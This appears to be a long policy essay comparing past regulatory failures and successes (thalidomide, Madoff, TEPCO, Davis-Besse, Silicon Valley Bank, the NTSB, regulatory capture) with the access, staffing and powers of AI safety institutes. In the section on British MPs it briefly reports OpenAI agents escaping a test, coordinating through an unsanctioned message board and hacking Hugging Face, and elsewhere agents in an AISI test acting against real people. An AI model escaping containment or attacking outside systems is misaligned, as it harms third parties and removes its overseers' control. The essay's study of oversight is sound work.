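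Reformers in Congress, led by Senator Estes Kefauver, had been fighting for a stronger drug law for five or six years. A *Washington Post* article about Kelsey and the recall of the drug ended the resistance, and Congress passed the 1962 amendments unanimously. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and a drug could no longer go on sale just because a deadline had passed. Doctors had to get patients' consent before giving them an experimental drug. Under the new law and the regulations that followed in 1963, companies also had to send the FDA their evidence before testing a drug on people, name their investigators and report alarming side effects immediately.

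### How the FDA's reputation grew

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, described Kelsey's refusal as "the most vivid event in building this reputation" in the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010). By reputation he means how an agency appears to its audiences, which for the FDA include doctors, drug companies, judges and politicians as well as the public. In *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter (2010) argues that this reputation has been the main source of the agency's power and also one of the limits on it. A company will hesitate to fight an agency that people believe protected their children. The limit presumably arises because an agency famous for a refusal has more to lose from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one, since patients who miss out on a good drug often never find out. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology,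 praises the book as history but found it less useful for explaining why regulators act as they do.

The public could see that Kelsey was right only because other countries had approved thalidomide. If every regulator had refused it, nobody would have known what harm they had prevented. Similarly, when an AI institute's warning leads a developer to fix a model, usually nobody learns what harm the warning prevented.

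It is less clear how much the public should have concluded about the FDA as a whole. The Los Angeles Times (2015) attributes the chief objections to Kelsey, though she called the work a team effort, and she had the file only because she was new. One good decision of that kind is weak evidence about an agency. The public had better grounds for trust later, when the law required every company to supply what Kelsey had needed to request. From 1967, her unit at the FDA checked the records of doctors who ran drug trials, because earlier inspections had found some falsifying their results.

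### Madoff

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American investment markets, had much more evidence about Bernard Madoff than Kelsey had about thalidomide. Madoff's fund was a Ponzi scheme, in which some investors' supposed profits are money from other investors. After Madoff confessed in December 2008, the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, reviewed the agency's conduct. His review covered about 3.7 million emails and interviews with 122 people.

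Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, told the Senate that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff's firm since June 1992. One arrived in three versions between 2000 and 2005 and eventually listed about thirty warning signs under the title "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". Another was a set of internal emails from a firm that had invested with Madoff. Its staff had worked out from public information that he could not be trading the options he claimed, because the exchanges did not handle enough of them and it was inconceivable that he could find anyone to take the other side privately.

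The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations of Madoff's advisory business. The experts Kotz hired said the most important step in such a case is to confirm the trades with someone other than the suspect. SEC staff came close to doing this every time but never did.

| Inquiry | Possible outside check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Examination and investigation, 1992 | Records of the Depository Trust Company, the central securities depository | Staff got the records from Madoff himself |
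| First examination, 2004–05 | Trading data from the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), an industry self-regulator | Staff drafted a request but never sent it, because reviewing the data would take too long |
| Second examination, 2004–05 | Records of the institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | It reported no activity, and the official who received the reply did not follow it up |
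| Investigation begun in 2006 | Options positions from the NASD, and documents from European trading partners | The NASD found no positions on the date in question, and staff took no further steps. They drafted a letter to Europe but did not send it |

Lack of skill was part of the problem. Kotz described the teams in both later examinations and the staff of the 2006 investigation as relatively inexperienced. The examiners spent most of their time on whether Madoff was trading ahead of his customers' orders, a lesser offence that he could have committed only if he was actually trading. The investigators were confused about basic aspects of his business.

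The examinations were also poorly organised. Two SEC offices were running almost identical ones at the same time, and neither knew about the other's until Madoff told one team that the other already had the documents it wanted. The examiners in the second examination testified that nobody had shown them the reply reporting no activity.

Staff also deferred to Madoff. When they caught him in contradictions, they asked him to explain and accepted even implausible answers. Kotz found no evidence that personal or financial ties had influenced the work, or that senior officials had interfered. But Madoff was a prominent figure who had served on SEC advisory committees, and the people questioning him had little experience.

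It doesn't take much skill to understand a reply that there were no trades, so I wouldn't treat a lack of skill alone as the main cause of the failure.

Organisation and deference probably did more damage than lack of expertise by that stage. But the three are connected, because examiners who don't know a subject can't check a confident answer against their own knowledge. Someone who understood the options market would have known that the volumes were impossible and had a reason to keep asking questions.

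The two agencies also had different defaults when evidence was missing. The FDA kept thalidomide off the market, while the SEC let Madoff stay in business.

The failed examinations were probably worse than no examinations. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and Kotz found that this encouraged more people to invest. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, these investors trusted a pass from an overseer that passes everything as much as they would have trusted one from a sound overseer.

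### Hiring against richer firms

Kelsey remembered that the FDA of 1960 paid doctors far less than they could earn elsewhere. It relied on people just out of training who would give it half a day, and it lost staff to drug companies. Regulators have since found several ways to compete for staff. Most of the evidence on these methods concerns whether they fill posts, and little of it covers whether the new staff catch more problems.

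The obvious remedy is a special pay scale. Congress freed the SEC from the general federal scale in 2002 and gave the FDA similar freedom for scientific posts in 2016. The SEC still sent inexperienced teams to examine Madoff in 2004 and 2005, so better pay was not enough there, although one case can't show that it didn't help.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an allowance to pay staff more than the civil service scale permits. *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an AISI job advertisement from August 2026, gives a range of £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, the £145,000 is made up of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 "technical allowance". The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. Senior researchers can earn more. In June, AISI's *Chief Research Officer* post had a salary of £230,000 to £240,000, well above the £100,000 to £162,500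 advertised for *Director AISI*.

Hiring speed can matter as much as pay. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that AI specialists expect to go from application to starting work in about a week. British law normally requires fair and open competition for civil service jobs, but the commission can make exceptions. Since AISI approached it in 2024, the commission has let the institute fill certain kinds of post without a full competition, provided candidates pass technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitors these appointments and publishes the senior ones. It considers the pilot a success and has extended the method to other bodies, though it helped design the scheme it is judging. Open competition protects against favouritism, so an overseer that gives it up needs effective monitoring of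 its appointments.

The AI Security Institute checks applicants' expertise as well as their credentials. Technical applicants take one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, according to its *Careers* page. After the Madoff fraud, Kotz was considering recommending that the SEC also give prospective examiners practical exercises before hiring them.

Many of the exceptional appointments are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing, a head of alignment and a research engineer at AISI, all approved for 24 months. Short terms bring in people with recent experience, which is valuable in a field that changes this fast, but the institute may lose them soon after they have learned how developers present their results.

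Secondments, in which another employer lends a member of staff, are often shorter still. The Civil Service Commission's *October 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) includes two lawyers on loan to the Serious Fraud Office, for 12 and 13 months. Secondments let an agency quickly get a skill it lacks, but a complicated investigation can easily outlast the loan, and a secondee from an AI developer would have a conflict of interest.

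Universities are another source of expertise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission funds scholarships for students who agree to work in the nuclear field afterwards, though that job can be at a company. AISI has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. Grants get a wider range of people working on a problem, but they don't give the institute someone who can test an unreleased model at short notice.

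The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) proposes a reserve of outside specialists whom the American government could call on in a crisis. The reserve might work well if officials prepared the contracts and clearances in advance. It is less suited to routine testing, and many of the specialists would presumably work for the companies involved.

AISI's experience suggests that pay is not decisive. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute has brought "top technical talent" into government despite paying less than the private sector.

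Its job advertisements offer access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and influence on government. If that is what attracts people, an institute that lost its access to models could soon lose its experts too.

### What the AI institutes can afford

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, according to its *About* page. The annual report of its parent department, DSIT, allocates it £240 million over the four years from 2026–27, an average of £60 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million but did not say over how long (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If spread across the same four years, this would raise the average to £90 million a year.

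CAISI receives $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The new British money would reduce that share to about an eleventh, on the same assumption about timing. Assuming a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 33 and leave almost nothing for computing. The centre has lost staff and has no permanent director. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

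AISI has also had departures. By November 2026 its careers page described Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Its recruiters look for replacements in the companies it tests, among other places. Its *Deputy Director Talent Operations* advertisement describes a team that seeks out researchers and engineers from frontier AI companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against stretching them across too many tasks, such as funding research or introducing AI into public services.

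### Checking and building

Some people doubt that any public body can keep up with the AI companies. The Institute for Law & AI argues that hiring hundreds of permanent specialists at competitive salaries would cost the American government too much, and that existing pay ceilings would probably prevent it anyway. It adds that the most current expertise usually belongs to people working at the technological frontier, most of whom are outside government. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports a similar concern from Wallich, a specialist who helped develop AI training that has reached more than 400 British civil servants. Wallich says public institutions are not adding safety staff as fast as private AI research is growing.

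The usual reply is that an overseer needs only enough skill to check a product, which is less than it takes to build one. Kelsey did not have to invent a better sedative. In the Madoff case, many private firms saw the same warning signs as the SEC and declined to invest, although they had no power to demand his records. Both cases support the reply, but in both, checking took fairly little work. Kelsey could reject a poor study by reading it, and the SEC could have asked the depository whether the trades existed.

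Some AI oversight resembles this. A small team of good scientists could do a good job of questioning a developer's claim that its tests show a model is safe. They can ask how many attempts the testers made, what tools the model was given and which dangers the tests left out.

Finding out independently what a model can do is much harder, because getting it to perform its best in a test takes many of the skills that developers use to improve their products. The tests are also becoming longer and more elaborate because frontier models can now, according to AISI, work on their own for days. Even containing the models during a test takes engineering skill, as AISI learned when agents in one of its tests acted against real people. AI also has no equivalent of the securities depository, so an evaluator who wants to know how a company trained a model mostly has to ask the company, much as the SEC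 asked Madoff.

AISI's record still counts against the strongest form of the objection. With a little over a hundred technical staff, it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models whose developers are far richer. That doesn't show what proportion it missed, and it is weak evidence of what CAISSI can do with an eighth of the money. Overseers can also gain some of the companies' speed by using AI coding agents themselves, though a developer may have a stronger model it has not released.

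How much expertise an overseer needs also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Merrell had to supply the evidence on thalidomide, so the FDA's dozen or so reviewers, some of them half-time, could stop a drug by finding gaps in the evidence. An "affirmative safety" rule would likewise require AI developers to pay for most of the testing and defend the results. AISI and CAISI cannot impose that burden, so they have to do much of the expensive work themselves.

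## Access and legal power

The SEC could have demanded the records that would have exposed Madoff, and the FDA could keep thalidomide off the market for as long as Kelsey found the application incomplete. AISI and CAISI have neither power. But legal power doesn't protect anyone by itself, and the SEC didn't demand those records. To see what a firm is doing, an overseer needs access to the firm's products, records and people, even against the firm's wishes. It also needs the power to stop the firm and officials who are willing to use it. An overseer may have some of these and lack others, and it can fail the public in different ways depending on which it lacks.

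### TEPCO and the missing cracks

In 1989 Kei Sugaoka, an engineer who inspected reactors for General Electric, found cracks in a steam dryer at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Sugaoka later said TEPCO staff had told his team to cut the cracks out of the inspection video. In 2000, after General Electric laid him off, he wrote to the Japanese government.

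Japan had just passed a law to protect nuclear whistleblowers. The New York Times article *Culture of Complicity Tied to Stricken Nuclear Plant* (Onishi and Belson, 2011) reported that the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, gave Sugaoka's name to TEPCO anyway. Instead of sending investigators, the agency told the company to inspect its own reactors, and TEPCO kept running them for two more years. The case progressed only after General Electric began to cooperate and pointed to other suspect records. In August 2002 the agency announced 29 suspected cases of falsification, some involving cracks in the shrouds around reactor cores. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

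Most of the false records came from inspections that TEPCO carried out itself, which the regulator didn't routinely examine. Parliament then made these inspections a legal duty and had a new public body audit them. But having inspectors present wasn't enough either. In October 2002 it emerged that workers had pumped air into a reactor's containment vessel during leak tests in 1991 and 1992 to hide how much it leaked. Government inspectors attended those tests and read the right instruments, but still got a false result.

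The agency had the power to enter the plants and, as it later showed, to close one. It couldn't use that power sensibly while it believed the reactors were sound. It also carelessly named Sugaoka, the one source that TEPCO didn't control. Any other engineer who was thinking of writing to the agency could see what had happened to him, so the agency probably lost other information without knowing it.

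AI evaluators similarly depend on what developers show them. A legal right to inspect a company's systems would reduce that dependence, as would employees who felt safe to talk.

### The shutdown order that the NRC drafted

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had all the power it needed over the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. In 2001 engineers at another American plant found dangerous cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water would escape. The NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year, but FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled in the spring. In November NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by 31 December.

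The NRC never issued the shutdown order. FirstEnergy offered extra precautions and agreed to refuel earlier than planned, and the NRC let the reactor run until 16 February 2002. Workers who then inspected the reactor's lid found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the pressurised water.

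In December 2002 the NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, reported that it had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also concluded that the agency had informally come to require "absolute proof of a safety problem" before closing a plant, although the legal standard was whether it had reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism and defended the decision as a judgement about safety.

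FirstEnergy bears some of the blame. Its nuclear subsidiary later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about past inspections of the lid, and it paid $28 million in 2006 to avoid prosecution. Nobody at the NRC knew about the hole, but its staff knew that the company had not shown the nozzles to be sound, and they had drafted their order on that ground. Kelsey had refused to approve a drug on the same kind of ground, without foreseeing the harm it would do.

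### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors tried to withdraw more than $40 billion. The bank had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. In April, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the Fed's own conduct. He reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average at similar banks. Supervisory findings are formal demands for a bank to fix a weakness, and many of these concerned how the bank managed its risks and its cash.

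Barr gave several reasons why supervisors hadn't escalated. The bank had tripled in size in two years, and when it passed a threshold the Fed moved it to another supervisory team, which took time to form its own view. Congress had relaxed the rules for banks of this size in 2018. Staff also told the review that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion, although no written policy required this. Supervisors didn't lower the bank's management rating until August 2022, when they also began drafting an informal agreement that would have required it to fix its problems. They still hadn't finished the draft when the bank collapsed seven months later.

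The supervisors were less well informed than the number 31 suggests. They didn't issue a finding about how the bank modelled its interest-rate risk until November 2022, so they had long missed the weakness that mattered most. Nobody knows whether a harsher approach would have saved the bank, but the Fed plainly saw that it was badly run and responded mainly with further requests.

At both Davis-Besse and the Fed, officials came to think they needed proof of danger before they could act, when the law let them act on much less. The mistake is understandable, because a shutdown causes immediate, visible losses that the firm will complain about, while the harm it prevents might never have occurred. In the invented example with a hundred dangerous models, an overseer that catches 80 but acts on only half of its findings leaves 60 on the market, the same number as an overseer that catches only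 40 and always acts.

Depositors couldn't have discovered any of this, because the findings were confidential. They could see that the Fed had strong legal powers, but they could infer little about whether it would use those powers. The public has better evidence that an overseer is willing to act when it has stopped something before, or when the law says in advance which results require it to act.

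### An investigator that cannot impose rules

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It can recommend changes, but it cannot ground an aircraft, fine an airline or write a safety rule. The transport secretary must reply to a recommendation within 90 days but may reject it. Yet people widely accept what the board says about why a plane crashed, and according to the board, regulators and companies have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations.

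The NTSB's lack of regulatory power may even help. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, so if it investigated a crash it might have to find fault with its own decision, while the NTSB has no such decision to defend. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s to make it more independent. Manufacturers and airlines give its investigators technical help during fact-finding, but they don't write its analysis.

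Regulators can take a long time to act on recommendations, though. TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. That December, the board called for systems to keep explosive vapour out of fuel tanks, but the FAA didn't require airlines to fit them until 2008. Someone who rightly believed the board's account of the explosion in 1997 would still have been wrong to conclude that aircraft tanks were now safe.

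So an overseer needs the power to stop a product for people to trust it to protect them, but it can report accurately without that power. A body like AISI still needs some legal powers to be believed. The NTSB has the right to enter a crash site, take the wreckage and subpoena records and witnesses. An airline can't refuse to hand over a flight recorder because it's busy, or because another government has asked it not to. Like the NTSB, AISI has no power to stop anything, but it also lacks the rights of access that make the NTSB's findings credible.

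### How AISI lost access to new models

*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It cites a Bloomberg report that the government had blocked Anthropic earlier that year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

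The effects first reached AISI in early September. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1, the first time the company had left it out of pre-release testing. Anthropic's announcement said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad. When the Liberal Democrat leader asked about this in the Commons, Prime Minister Andy Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but might also help to keep people safe. A Cabinet Office spokesperson was more specific, saying that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the previous week (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

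On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The stated aim, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report the next day. Anthropic appeared to have complied, and neither company would comment.

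The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind and would again let developers give AISI early access. The Straits Times took this as a sign that Washington was becoming more open to international work on AI safety. The news came two days after Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from the Politico report to the restoration of access. Anthropic had begun withholding Mythos 5.1 at least 15 days before that report, so the disruption lasted more than a month and covered the launches of 22 September. AISI could test those models afterwards, but if the reports are right, it could not find a weakness in them before customers did.

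It is hard to know how much to blame the developers. A company that depends on the US government for permission to export its models has strong reasons to grant such a request, and wanting to repair one's own networks first is reasonable. But neither company told the public that it was withholding its models at the government's request, or what would happen to the tests AISI had missed. Most of what people know about the episode comes from anonymous officials who spoke to newspapers.

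The reason for withholding a model from testing also affects what the public should conclude. Suppose, in the same invented example of a thousand models, that developers withhold half of the 100 dangerous ones and a tenth of the 900 safe ones. Then 50 of the 140 untested models are dangerous, or about 36%, and people should be wary of any untested model. If a government instead withholds 140 models for reasons unrelated to safety, about 10% of them are dangerous, the same share as in the full thousand. Outsiders who saw that a test was missing in September couldn't tell which case applied.

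### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn about models from the people who build them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

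The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him it objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle who is right because they don't have the messages. An AI company has secrets that employees shouldn't pass on, including details that would help attackers, so a rule about how staff share information with METR could be sensible. But METR has no power to demand anything from OpenAI. If employees now check every conversation with a lawyer, METR will learn less, whether or not the company meant that to happen. Sugaoka's case is different because he wrote to a regulator under a law meant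 to protect him, and a private evaluator cannot offer employees that protection.

### What British MPs found missing

Calls for stronger powers in Britain began before Anthropic withheld its model. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, coordinating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ask the AI minister which rules required developers to report such incidents and whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

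The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave its own answer in November. It calls AISI's work "invaluable" but says that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It lists ten gaps in the British framework. Five of them affect what the state can see:

- it has no legal right of access to models;
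- nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims;
- developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before a release;
- they don't have to report incidents;
- whistleblowers have too little protection.

Three more gaps concern the government's power to stop or limit AI. It cannot restrict or halt the deployment of a model, it has too few controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally, and it lacks safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as those of open-weight models. The committee also found no adequate way for people harmed by AI to get redress. The last of the ten gaps is that Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk it will accept. This affects officials' willingness to act, because a written threshold would make it harder for them to keep asking for more proof, as officials at the NRC and the Fed did.

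The committee makes recommendations on each gap but concludes that no single measure would be enough. It suggests a combination of targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It wants the government to explain in one strategy how these would fit together. It also says that a government answerable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable, which would leave AISI to measure dangers and ministers to decide how to respond. That division resembles the one between the NTSB and the FAA, and it would work only if ministers gave some body powers like the FAA's.

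MPs have also had some trouble getting a meeting with AISI. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director on 7 September that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite until September, when AISI offered a date during a recess. This was a small failure compared with those above, but most citizens can't question AISI themselves and depend on MPs to do it.

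### AISI's warning to the Prime Minister

AISI's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and he asked them to publish the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much stronger systems. The directors also thought that AI which improves itself without human involvement had come much closer. They supported the warning with AISI's measurements of the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete by itself. Woollacott (2026),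 in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that this length had been doubling every eight months, that the doubling time had fallen below five months by February, and that the strongest models since had improved faster still.

The passages that Burnham and the newspapers quoted strengthen the argument for a right of access and a power to stop a model, though they contain no call for either. If AI starts to improve itself, it will do so inside companies, using unreleased models. An institute that sees a model a few weeks before launch may see it too late, because tests before release were designed for a product that becomes dangerous when customers get it.

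Burnham's reply relied on persuasion. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says he wants international agreement that developers should report incidents quickly and that independent experts should be able to check how they manage risks. For now he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The announcement also promises a cybersecurity law requiring essential services such as hospitals to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent escaped from a test and seriously attacked a British hospital, the hospital would have to report it, but the agent's developer might have no legal duty to do so. The clause on inspecting AI companies that ministers reportedly proposed in October could change that if it becomes law.

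### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Act already gives the European Commission most of the powers that the MPs found missing. The Commission can require a developer to hand over documents about a general-purpose model. If the documents aren't enough, or if there is reason to suspect a serious risk across the EU, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. For this it can ask for access to the source code as well as the ordinary online connection. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The makers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents.

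| Overseer | Can it demand access by law? | Can it stop a product or activity by law? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Yes | Yes |
| Federal Reserve | Yes | Yes, through enforcement orders |
| NTSB | Yes, after an accident | No |
| EU AI Office, for the Commission | Yes | Yes |
| AISI | No | No |
| CAISSI | No | No |

Unlike a drug maker, however, an AI developer can release its product without waiting for the regulator to agree that it is safe, so the Commission would normally have to act after release. The Act also covers only models on the European market, so the AI Office probably had no clearer right than AISI to examine Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. The public can't yet know whether the Commission would use its new powers against a large developer. The Fed's legal powers over Silicon Valley Bank also looked strong in 2022, the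 year before the bank failed.

### The case for voluntary access

The main advantage of voluntary access was speed. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. AISI was testing unreleased models well before then. A law drafted in 2021 might also have described the wrong tests, since legislators at the time were not thinking of agents that work by themselves for days.

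Its supporters also expect deeper access from a willing developer than from a reluctant one. Engineers who want the testers to succeed can explain an odd result, provide a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and mention a weakness that nobody asked about. A company that acts only because the law requires it may send only what the law lists, after its lawyers have reviewed it. TEPCO's engineers, for example, complied with every scheduled inspection while hiding the problems the inspectors were looking for.

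Cooperation is especially valuable to a country like Britain, which has little power over companies based in California. If Britain demanded too much, a developer could release its models there later, or not at all. The committee points out that most advanced models come from American and Chinese firms beyond Britain's legal reach.

The events of September suggest that goodwill is not enough to secure access. There is no sign that Anthropic had fallen out with AISI or lost interest in its findings. A third party's request ended the access, and another decision by the same party restored it. Voluntary arrangements can be made quickly, but this worked against AISI because a developer can withdraw access just as quickly. The depth of AISI's earlier access didn't help either, since the institute could learn little from tests of earlier models about the ones it hadn't received.

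A British access law might have helped a little, because the White House made a request rather than issuing a legal order. A company with a statutory duty to share its models with AISI could have cited that duty to decline the request. The law would have been much weaker against a formal American export ban, or for a model that the developer didn't offer in Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead advise AISI to put more effort into other work, such as helping private testing firms meet high standards. That would make the institute less vulnerable, but the public would still need somebody to examine new models before release.

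Regulators can have legal powers and still get voluntary cooperation. American pilots have voluntarily reported their own mistakes and near misses to a confidential NASA system since 1976, while the FAA has kept its power to ground them. NRC inspectors who work at a plant every day also talk to its staff without issuing an order each time. A law could guarantee AISI a minimum, such as a fixed period of access to every frontier model sold in Britain and prompt notice of serious incidents, and leave developers free to offer more. The American institute would benefit from a similar minimum. Developers have less reason to refuse the American government than the British one, but the American institute also depends on voluntary agreements, and the government kept its testing framework unpublished for weeks.

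## Regulatory capture and closeness to firms

An overseer gets much of its information from the people it oversees. Developers' engineers explain odd results to AISI, and American bank examiners have desks inside the largest banks. An overseer that works this closely with firms may end up serving them, which critics call regulatory capture. People also use the phrase for bribery, timid inspectors and almost any rule that a company likes.

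### From Stigler to a stricter test

People suspected regulators of siding with the firms they oversee before the term "regulatory capture" existed. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision, but that the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected the commission to increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged.

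The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can coerce people, which even the largest firm cannot do. An industry can use that power to keep out new rivals, fix prices, hold back substitute products or collect subsidies.

Stigler tested the idea on the limits that every American state set on truck size and weight in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted strict limits where trucks competed with them, mainly on short journeys. He found looser limits in states where farmers owned more trucks, the average rail journey was longer and the roads were better. For four-wheeled trucks, these three factors accounted for half of the variation between states. The rules favored railroads especially blatantly in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck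 could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the words "regulatory capture". A later essay in ProMarket argues that Stigler overclaimed when he offered his thesis "as a rule". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, have a more basic objection. Stigler thought researchers should infer a law's real purpose from who gained by it, but almost every regulation benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. For example, airlines gain from aircraft safety rules because people buy more tickets when they believe flying is safe, but that doesn't show that the airlines captured the regulator.

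Carpenter and Moss use "capture" both for an outcome and for the process that leads to it. In either case, the rules or their enforcement are "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" to serve the regulated firms, and this happens "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

1. say what the public interest is in this case, specifically enough that an opponent could show the account to be wrong;
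2. show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The first step is hard because people disagree about what is good for the public. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one possible standard is the purpose of laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. Accusers most often skip the third step, which requires more than a motive and a suspicious sequence of events. Carpenter and Moss compare such evidence to a quarrel that neighbours heard between a murder victim and his son a few days before the killing. The police should investigate the son, but nobody should convict him on the quarrel alone. By this standard, Olney's letter is weak evidence, since it records what one railroad lawyer expected the commission to do. Carpenter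 and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which allowed no new trunk airlines between 1938 and Stigler's article, comes closest of any American case to meeting the standard, but that proof of the industry's role is still missing.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better without the rules, or with an entirely new agency. Stigler had in mind firms that wanted more regulation, to keep competitors out. In recent decades, though, the plausible cases have mostly involved firms that wanted weaker rules or weaker enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture". This is probably the more relevant danger for AI overseers, since the institutes mostly have no power to keep anyone out of the market.

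### Cultural capture

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes how an honest official may come to favour an industry without being offered a bribe or a job. Officials are more likely to adopt a view if it comes from someone they regard as one of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone they know socially. Kwak's evidence comes from psychology and economics experiments. In one, people sorted into arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group. In another, researchers labelled some players "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.

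These experiments show that such influences exist, but not how strong they are in a regulator's office. Kwak offers an anecdote about a real regulator. In 2010, officials who were setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the institution's own regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak thinks this attitude was natural at the time, because none of the main federal bank regulators had consumer protection as its primary job, so few people joined them to defend customers against banks.

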